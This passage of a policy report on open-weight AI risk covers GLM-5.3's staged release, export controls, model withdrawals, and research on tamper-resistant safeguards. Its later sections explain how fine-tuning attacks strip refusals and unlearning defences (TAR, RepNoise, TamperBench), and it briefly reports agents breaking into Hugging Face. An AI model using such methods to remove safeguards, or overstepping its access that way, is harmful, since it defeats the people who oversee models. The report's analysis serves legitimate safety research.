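Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known bug. That was slightly ahead of the best American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a bug into an attack, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor,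 GLM-5.2, and over 75% for the best American models.

The company therefore said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. No one could download the model during this time, but security partners and ordinary customers could use it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says that the model was available the same day through Z.ai's coding subscription, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices from $18 a month. The partners may have had a version with fewer restrictions, but the reports don't make this clear.

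The weights came out on 25 August, three days before the deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian software company noze. The stage had lasted eleven days. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) notes that the account of safety testing and hardening during that time comes from Z.ai itself. The model's page gives detailed ability scores but no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell what the partners tried, what they found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

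Staging gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can run it unsupervised. Z.ai and its partners used its models to search 269 open-source projects. In another article on the release, noze reports that the public register listed 2,436 flaws by 18 August, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Only 53 had become public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, a period of secrecy meant to let programmers fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. The totals don't show how many had fixes by 25 August, but a week is very little time to fix so many, especially since people have to check each report. In an earlier search using CyberGym's methods, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

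The other gain is a last chance to stop, since Z.ai could have cancelled the publication until 25 August. The value of this option depends on whether the developer would use it. Z.ai announced the publication date before the testing had finished and then published early. It might still have stopped if the partners had found something alarming, but it did not say in advance what would count as alarming. A stage with a published test and no fixed publication date would be a stronger safeguard.

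Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after publication. By 2 September, other people had made smaller versions that run on cheaper computers, and users had downloaded one set of them more than 74,000 times. A few days later, the model's page listed 37 such versions and three fine-tuned ones. A partner's controlled environment offers no protection against these copies. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep requiring organisations to register for the hosted models most capable of attacks for as long as they like.

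People disagreed about how much danger the publication added. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. On the other side, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a test by the American and British AI institutes of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

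That is good evidence about Kimi K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests. Epoch AI's October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks also suggests that the concern was justified, and it shows a limit of staged release. Defenders can use a two-week head start to fix flaws that exist now, but programmers will introduce new ones every month after attackers have the model.

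### Platforms, cloud companies and export law

After publication, other organisations still control some of the things that people need in order to find or run a model.

Sites such as Hugging Face control the easiest way to get an open model. They can gate a model, require information from uploaders or take a model down, which the next section discusses. Xu and colleagues modelled two rules a site could adopt to keep usage terms from being lost as models are adapted. Copying the parent model's licence to any descendant without one wouldn't make much difference unless the site did it almost every time, and it wouldn't help where the ancestors had no stated terms either. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms would help even with moderate enforcement.

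Evidence from Python's main library of software packages supports the idea that better records help. Each package there lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, and Xu and colleagues found no comparable collapse in licence terms. The comparison is loose, since using a software package is not much like fine-tuning a model. A declaration also improves only the rule, and platform duties reach only people who upload or search on the large sites and want to stay on them. Those duties miss torrents, private copies and sites in countries that choose not to cooperate.

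Cloud companies matter because the largest models need so much memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and the official version stores most of them in one byte each, so the file takes up about 750 gigabytes. That is several times what any single AI chip holds, so most users depend on a host. A host can watch for misuse, as the previous section described, but a company that only rents out machines usually knows who is paying and doesn't look at which model they run.

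Noze reports that Z.ai's licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A business that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves, so the review could serve commercial as well as safety purposes. The condition applies to the kind of company on which a licence works, one that is easy to find and has a lot to lose. It does not cover smaller hosts, which make up most of the places a customer could go after being refused by a large cloud company.

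*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, proposing that companies that distribute open-weight models commercially bear some legal responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. This would give hosts a reason to check their customers even when the licence doesn't require it. Liability would not affect an anonymous uploader or somebody with their own hardware. It is also possible to run a large model without enough memory to hold it. Noze mentions a program that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size, with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest from disk. The program is slow, but usable for someone who needs only a few answers.

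Export law can quickly restrict access to a hosted model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The order affected many people it was not aimed at, but it did keep the models from foreign users.

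According to Park (2026), Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence four days later, with a promise of "technical access without borders" on its page. The American directive was addressed to one American company and did not apply to Z.ai. US export rules also do little to restrict published American weights, because they generally don't cover information that is already public. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

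Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies hardware as the most useful one, because governments can track chips, whereas anyone can copy weights. It also proposes limits on such controls, including independent audits and expiry dates, so that governments cannot use them for censorship. Controls on chips affect anyone who needs many new ones, such as a company that wants to serve a big model to millions of people. They miss people whose computers are already good enough, and the necessary computers are getting cheaper in at least one respect, because Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It has less than half as many weights as the full model and no security-review clause, and by 2 September users had downloaded it almost five times as often.

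## Withdrawing or repairing a model after release

Licences, gated downloads and export rules try to control who gets a model. If a developer discovers a serious flaw after release, people already have the model, and the developer has to withdraw it. Withdrawal means ending the model's use or replacing it with a repaired version. A complete withdrawal does both and also stops new people from getting the faulty model.

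A host can withdraw a model, replace it with a repaired version, and end use of the old one, because every user depends on its servers. An open-weight developer can delete the model from its own page and publish a repaired version, but it can't end the use of existing copies. Deleting the model slows new downloads but doesn't stop them, because anyone with a copy can upload it again.

### How Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

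Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, it received a US order to suspend access for foreign users, which led it to switch both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening, got his last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error a minute later, less than five hours after the order arrived.

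According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic called this a minor bypass that involved only routine defensive work.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. It came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, and users had no way to keep the old version.

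The shutdown hurt users. Anthropic complained that the government had forced it to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other developers to consider whether they need the nationality checks that Anthropic lacked. Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that a downloaded model would have kept working after that Friday evening. A business that depends on a model has good reason to want a copy that nobody else can switch off, though this also means that nobody can switch off a criminal's copy.

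This shutdown also probably didn't prevent much harm. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, anyone with a copy of Kimi could have done the same work throughout the 19 days.

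### Taking published weights down

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and published two sizes of it on Hugging Face. A few hours later, the team tried to withdraw the model by deleting them. It told users on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. Microsoft required approval from an internal safety board before anyone published a model, according to a press report that Slashdot relayed. The team promised to finish the test and re-release the model, but apparently never did.

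By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded the files and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported the following week. They were allowed to do this because Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution and can't be revoked by the developer.

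OctoAI, a company that hosted open-weight models, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, OctoAI invited readers to try the model. OctoAI also ran toxicity tests, which Microsoft's team had skipped. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep swapping in the best available variant, so a search for the withdrawn model by name could have missed this copy.

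Microsoft could not withdraw the model after its few hours online, because copies lasted for years. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page of one re-uploaded copy, showed 9,808 downloads in a month in July 2026. Commercial hosts offered the model until 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a listing from a service that passes requests to many hosts. The last hosts probably dropped it because it was old. There is no sign that the copies did particular harm. A missing test doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, and Microsoft had made this one by fine-tuning a model that was already public.

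Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 is a less clear case, because it may not have been intended as a safety measure. The image generator was trained on LAION, a huge collection of links to captioned images in which a Stanford study had found child abuse material. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION had just released a cleaned-up collection. The study's author, David Thiel, welcomed this but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images, because cleaning the data doesn't change a model already trained on it. The study had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and lightly filtered version, as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

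Stable Diffusion v1.5 stayed available on Hugging Face, where a community account offered it under the label "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". The figure beside the model was 3.77 million in an April 2025 copy of its page and 2.36 million in Hugging Face's November listing. Hugging Face normally shows a model's downloads over the past month in that position, though many of these come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly.

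Microsoft may have had a similar experience with Mage-Flow, a more recent family of image models. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a post on an anonymous site, describes users sharing copies after the official pages disappeared and advising each other to back up the code still on GitHub. This is weak evidence, but the reaction is plausible because a take-down gives people who want a model a reason to copy it.

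A platform can also act on its own. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of 4chan. Copies remained available elsewhere. Platforms could go further and search for exact duplicates of a withdrawn model by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. After Runway deleted *Stable Diffusion v1.5* from Hugging Face, a user created an archive page there containing a file with the same hash as the original, so the site could easily find that copy. But changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the search would miss fine-tuned and compressed versions.

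Tse and colleagues nevertheless regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control once a developer has published its weights. This is probably right, since casual users rely on the largest distribution site and most users of very large models rely on a company to host them.

### Why a repaired version reaches only some users

Replacing a faulty model is easier than removing it. Popular software for loading models from Hugging Face fetches the latest files under a model's name unless the user has chosen a particular version. If the developer replaces the files, services that use this default get the repair the next time they load the model from the site.

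A user that keeps the weights on its own machines, such as a bank, has to hear about the repair, download what may be hundreds of gigabytes, and check that its applications still work. If it has fine-tuned the model, it may also have to repeat the fine-tuning. Many people fine-tune by training an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights, and an adapter may work badly with different weights.

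Versions that other people have published are even harder to repair, because they aren't linked to the developer's new files. Each one stays faulty until its uploader rebuilds it, and many uploaders will have lost interest by then. In their study of licence terms, Xu and colleagues traced about 70 descendants for each original model, so repairs would depend on many people who mostly don't know each other. Tse and colleagues add that a large share of applications rely on a few base models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

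Whether people install a repair also depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a model writes insecure code or gives wrong drug doses, the flaw hurts its users, and most will want the repaired version once they know about it. If the model helps people write malware, those people will keep the old version, and the developer's announcement will help them identify it. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore reduce accidents by publishing a repair, but can do very little about misuse. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, everyone had to use the new classifier, so it did not have to distinguish between accidents and misuse.

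### Laws that assume the developer is in control

Some legislators have tried to make withdrawal a legal duty. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all of its derivatives, including unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions. The duty would have applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled.

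The shutdown duty would therefore have done nothing about weights that other people had already copied, even though it sounded like protection against dangerous open models. An open-weight developer could have complied by being able to switch off its own servers, even while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, limited the duty in this way to answer critics of earlier drafts, who had objected that no developer could promise to shut down other people's copies and that the duty would amount to a ban on publishing large models. The critics had a point, since the only way to guarantee that every copy can be shut down is never to release the weights.

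Other parts of SB 1047 would have mattered more for open weights because they would have applied before release. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and plan for how people might modify their models. The bill also asked them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a sensible precaution given what happened to Fable 5's users. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety practices but has no shutdown duty.

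Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can make these requests from August 2026.

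The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but the definitions are the obvious guide for models too. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market if it is still in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the companies using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. For open weights, the Commission could have the developer delete its own download page, stop serving the model through its API and cancel planned versions. These steps would be most useful in the first hours after a release, but the Commission is unlikely to act that fast. The WizardLM-2 case suggests that even a few hours may be too slow.

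A recall would be harder. The developer could ask the hosts and businesses it knew about to stop using the model, but it would have no register of users like the register of owners that a car maker can usually consult. Car owners also want working brakes, whereas people using a model to do harm don't want it repaired. Because the Act defines both measures by what they aim to achieve, a developer could probably satisfy the Commission while most copies kept running.

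The Commission can sometimes act against people who modify a model because, as Tse and colleagues point out, someone who changes a model significantly can become its provider under EU rules and take on a provider's duties. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a significant change is one that uses about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the uploaders of most "abliterated" models would not count as providers. National authorities can separately order unsafe products off the European market, which would affect a company that had built the faulty model into something it sells there. Legal enforcement, like a repair, mostly reaches people who can be found and have a reason to cooperate.

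### The cost of a flaw that nobody can withdraw

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw a model is worth. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real model. Suppose that a release has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cost society 10 units of damage for every month that people use the model. The expected loss is the chance of the flaw, multiplied by the monthly damage and the number of months:

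expected loss = 0.05 × 10 × months = 0.5 × months.

The expected loss is 1 if a host notices the flaw and withdraws the model after two months, but 12 if the same model is open-weight and people use it for 24 months before moving on to something better. Two years is a reasonable guess at how long people use a model, given that hosts offered WizardLM-2 for 31 months.

If another developer publishes an equally capable open model in month 6, and people could use it to do the same damage, then the damage from that point on would happen even if the first developer had never published anything. Only the first six months count against the first developer's release, and the expected loss falls to 3. This is the release's marginal risk. The total damage hasn't fallen, however, and the first developer can't know on release day whether a rival will appear. If it thinks the chance is one in two, it should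 expect a loss of 7.5, halfway between 3 and 12.

The smaller figure also applies only to some flaws. A rival that is just as good at writing malware makes the first model less important to criminals. But if the first model writes insecure code, the rival helps only users who switch to it.

The table also shows the value of a pre-release test that catches half of all serious flaws, assuming the developer fixes whatever it finds.

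| Release | Months of damage counted | Expected loss | Loss that the test prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, stopped after 2 months | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open, with an equal open model from month 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Open, no equal model for 24 months | 24 | 12 | 6 |

The same test is worth three to twelve times as much to society when the developer plans to publish the weights. A developer that took this damage seriously would therefore keep testing an open model well after it would have released a hosted one. A host that finds the flaw a month after release can still prevent most of the damage, while an open-weight developer can only publish a repair. If the people who account for half of the damage install the repair at the end of month 2, the expected loss falls from 12 to 6.5, but it hardly falls if the flaw mainly helps criminals.

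The comparison favors hosting because it assumes that the host notices the flaw. If noticing it took a year, the expected loss would be 6, which is worse than the open release with a rival. Hosts do miss things, and some of the misuse in Anthropic's own reports went on for weeks before the company stopped it.

Testing can't rule out every flaw. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass, which Anthropic considered minor, and the government had learned of it by the third day. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

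A developer can find more flaws by hosting a model before publishing its weights, as in a staged release. In the example, if two months of hosting exposed the flaw and the developer then cancelled publication, the expected loss would be 1 instead of 12. Hosting first would also make everyone wait two months for the weights. Some flaws appear only after the weights are altered, which hosted users can't do, so the developer has to make those changes itself before deciding whether to publish.

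## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Only the safeguards inside the weights go with every copy of a published model, and anyone with a copy can modify it. Tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal workings that weakens its safeguards. Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that withstand tampering, but outside tests have usually found these safeguards weaker than they first appeared.

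### What tamper resistance means

Tamper resistance is how much effort an attacker needs to make a safeguard fail by tampering with the model while keeping it useful. Anyone making a claim about tamper resistance therefore has to specify the safeguard, the attacker's budget and how much ability the model must keep.

An attacker's budget consists of computing, data and skill. Researchers usually measure computing in fine-tuning steps, but the work in each step depends on how many examples it processes, so 500 steps with 64 examples each involve four times as many examples as 500 steps with 16. Data matters because anyone can write examples of a model agreeing to a harmful request, while accurate text on making a virus more dangerous is scarce. Skill helps an attacker pick settings that work, but a patient attacker with less skill can partly compensate by trying many.

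The definition has to include usefulness because otherwise a developer or an attacker could succeed by ruining the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could make any model perfectly resistant by overwriting its weights with noise. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, pushed the model Qwen3-8B towards harmful answers regardless of the side effects, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged would be little help to a criminal, even if it complied with every request.

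In symbols, let θ be the published weights and let an attack a turn them into new weights a(θ). H measures how much harmful help a model gives, and U measures its general usefulness. For a budget B and a minimum usefulness u, the worst outcome is

H*(B, u) = max H(a(θ)), over all attacks a that cost at most B and leave U(a(θ)) ≥ u.

The safeguard survives the budget if H* stays below the level of harmful help that the developer has decided to accept.

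No series of failed attacks can confirm that a safeguard is impossible to remove, because a longer or better attack might succeed. The claim is also almost certainly false, since someone with enough money could train the missing ability into the model from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

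Other people can check a claim such as "This safeguard survives 500 steps of fine-tuning on these kinds of data" by running the attacks, and one successful attack refutes it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this kind of claim to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is long enough for the guards to arrive. Even this limited claim is hard to establish for a model, because H* is a maximum over all attacks within the budget and testers try only some of them.

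### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

In refusal training, the most common in-model safeguard, the developer shows a finished model examples of good refusals or rewards it for refusing. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer, so an attacker only has to change how it responds. This takes very little training, which is why removing refusals from a large Llama 2 model cost less than $200 in the experiment that Toh and Jain cite.

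Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. The developer assembles a "forget set" of dangerous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then trains the model to do badly on the first while changing as little as possible on the second. Many methods alter the model's internal representations, the numbers it calculates between reading a text and predicting the next token. One method, circuit breaking, pushes the representations of harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model can no longer process the text coherently.

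It is uncertain whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Earlier research found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which more fine-tuning can remove. If unlearning works the same way, an attacker could recover the knowledge without reteaching it to the model. Some researchers have instead tried to train false beliefs about dangerous procedures into models, but such beliefs have so far been hard to instil reliably or at scale.

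The third approach is to keep dangerous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take more data and computing. The drawback is that the developer has to filter the data before training starts, whereas it can add refusal training or unlearning to a finished model in days. If the filter missed something, the developer may have to train the model again from scratch.

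### How TAR simulates an attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed, tries to make unlearning hard to undo. It begins with an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles the model's representations of dangerous text, which fine-tuning would easily reverse. It then strengthens this safeguard with two nested training loops:

1. The inner loop simulates an attack. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps on data that would bring the dangerous knowledge back.
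2. The program tests the attacked version on dangerous text and calculates a tamper-resistance loss. This loss is low when the attacked version has no idea which token comes next.
3. The program tests the unattacked weights on ordinary text and calculates a retain loss. This loss rises if the model's predictions get worse or its representations drift away from what they were before the loops started.
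4. The outer loop adjusts the unattacked weights slightly to reduce both losses, and the inner loop starts again from the adjusted weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues went through 750 rounds of this for dangerous knowledge. The outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, and the two λs set how much each goal counts. For biology they set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

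Ordinary unlearning makes the published weights bad at answering dangerous questions. TAR measures its first loss after the attack, so its training favors weights that stay bad at this even after someone trains them to improve. This requires an approximation, because it may not be feasible to calculate how a small change in θ would affect the result of 64 more training steps. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + δ. It can then calculate the correction at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

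The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a big difference. An earlier method by other researchers tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. They therefore rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible after the attack, and in their experiments this eventually kept the simulated attacker from succeeding at any point in its training.

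### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Attackers tried up to 26 times to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, varying the data and settings and using 500 steps by default. All scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

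| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In several cases, the other methods did as well as TAR before the attacks, but the attacks undid nearly all of their effect. TAR kept the model close to random guessing in all three subjects.

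The last column shows the drop in general knowledge scores, which averaged 10.6 percentage points. This is more serious than it sounds because guessing on the test gives 25%. In the biology version, the undefended model scored 42.3 points above guessing and the TAR model scored 29.7 above, so TAR removed about 30% of the model's measurable general knowledge. Few developers would publish a model with that handicap when a competitor's model has no such defence.

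TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests got through with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3. This fits the difference between knowledge and willingness, since an attacker has to change much less to restore a model's willingness to answer than to restore knowledge it lacks.

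Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claim between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, they claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, which Qi and colleagues describe as a claim of up to 5,000 steps against 28 attackers. In the abstract of the later version, which has 26 attackers, they claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps. They thank Qi and several of his co-authors in the later version for useful discussions, so the criticism probably influenced the change.

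### What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, re-tested the published models of TAR and of RepNoise, a method that pushes the representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original developers said their methods could withstand, so the results could not easily be dismissed as outside the developers' claims.

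Qi and colleagues first repeated attacks from the original tests of RepNoise and TAR. The original RepNoise test program always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also ran three of TAR's original biology attacks five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack recovered more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

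The average hid this because some runs failed. An attacker can discard failures, so an attack that works only one time in three will succeed at least once in five tries about 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵).

Averaging over different attacks has the same problem. In a hypothetical test where 20 of 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and the other six restore it to 68%, the average is about 35%, even though six attacks almost fully succeeded. TAR's reported biology score was roughly the same as that average. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the original tests used the same method on the same data with different settings, so the count also overstated how varied the attacks were.

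Small changes to an attack also mattered. Using a standard fine-tuning program instead of the original researchers' own made the attacks on both methods more reliable. TAR's protection also seemed to depend on instability in the attacker's first few steps, and it largely disappeared when the researchers avoided this instability. Tamirisa and colleagues had designed their loss to prevent a similar weakness.

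The study then tested whether the safeguards had removed the knowledge. If they had, training a model on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. But RepNoise models recovered much of their ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. TAR's biology score rose from chance to near its original level after 1,000 steps of training on the retain set, the text whose knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The retain set contains ordinary biology, which might help a little with questions on dangerous biology, but this is unlikely to explain such a large and fast recovery. Most of the knowledge was therefore probably still in the model.

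The first TAR model revealed some of the suppressed knowledge even without fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the same questions into Llama 3's usual message format. A second version no longer had this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues tested only two methods on small models, so their results do not rule out durable safeguards. They say that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. Their results also show that developers are poorly placed to measure the strength of their own defence, because they know which attacks they prepared it for.

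### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Before TamperBench, each defence came with its own tests, so nobody could compare the defences properly. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, under the same conditions. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

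The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate a user who accidentally damages a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Six train the model on harmful material, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. For each combination of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. This approximates H* with an explicit budget and a minimum level of usefulness. Testing 21 models took more than 7,000 attempts.

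Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of deliberately harmful training had similar average effects, between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker doesn't have to find the most effective one.

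The added defences made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only about 18% on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of this drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The refusal test is somewhat unfair to TAR because its developers had reported only a modest gain in refusals.

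The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On the two instruction-tuned models, four defences left average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others cut the Llama models' general ability from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR had a slight effect on one model and none on the other two.

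Larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 for harmfulness, against 0.83 for the version with eight billion. By these measurements, removing refusals takes very little data.

A high TamperBench score shows that a model will try to help with harmful requests, but it doesn't measure whether a model of this size knows enough to help anyone build a weapon. TamperBench also didn't test filtered training data, and most of its models are far smaller than the most capable open-weight models.

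The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, all of these models still scored at least 0.82.

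This weak attack resembles what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on customer messages and a few bad ones slip in. Even harmless fine-tuning made the models in TamperBench more harmful. A defence that prevents such accidents is worth having, since most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to break it. It would also help a host that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. But someone who wants to remove the safeguard will use more steps and more harmful data.

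*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines how such defences fail under continued training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries the obvious remedy of simulating larger attacks while training the defence. This is expensive because, in a method like TAR, the developer has to simulate attacks repeatedly, whereas a real attacker has to succeed only once. A large company can spend far more than most attackers, but the defence also reduces the model's abilities, and keeping the model useful has so far been the harder constraint.

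### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

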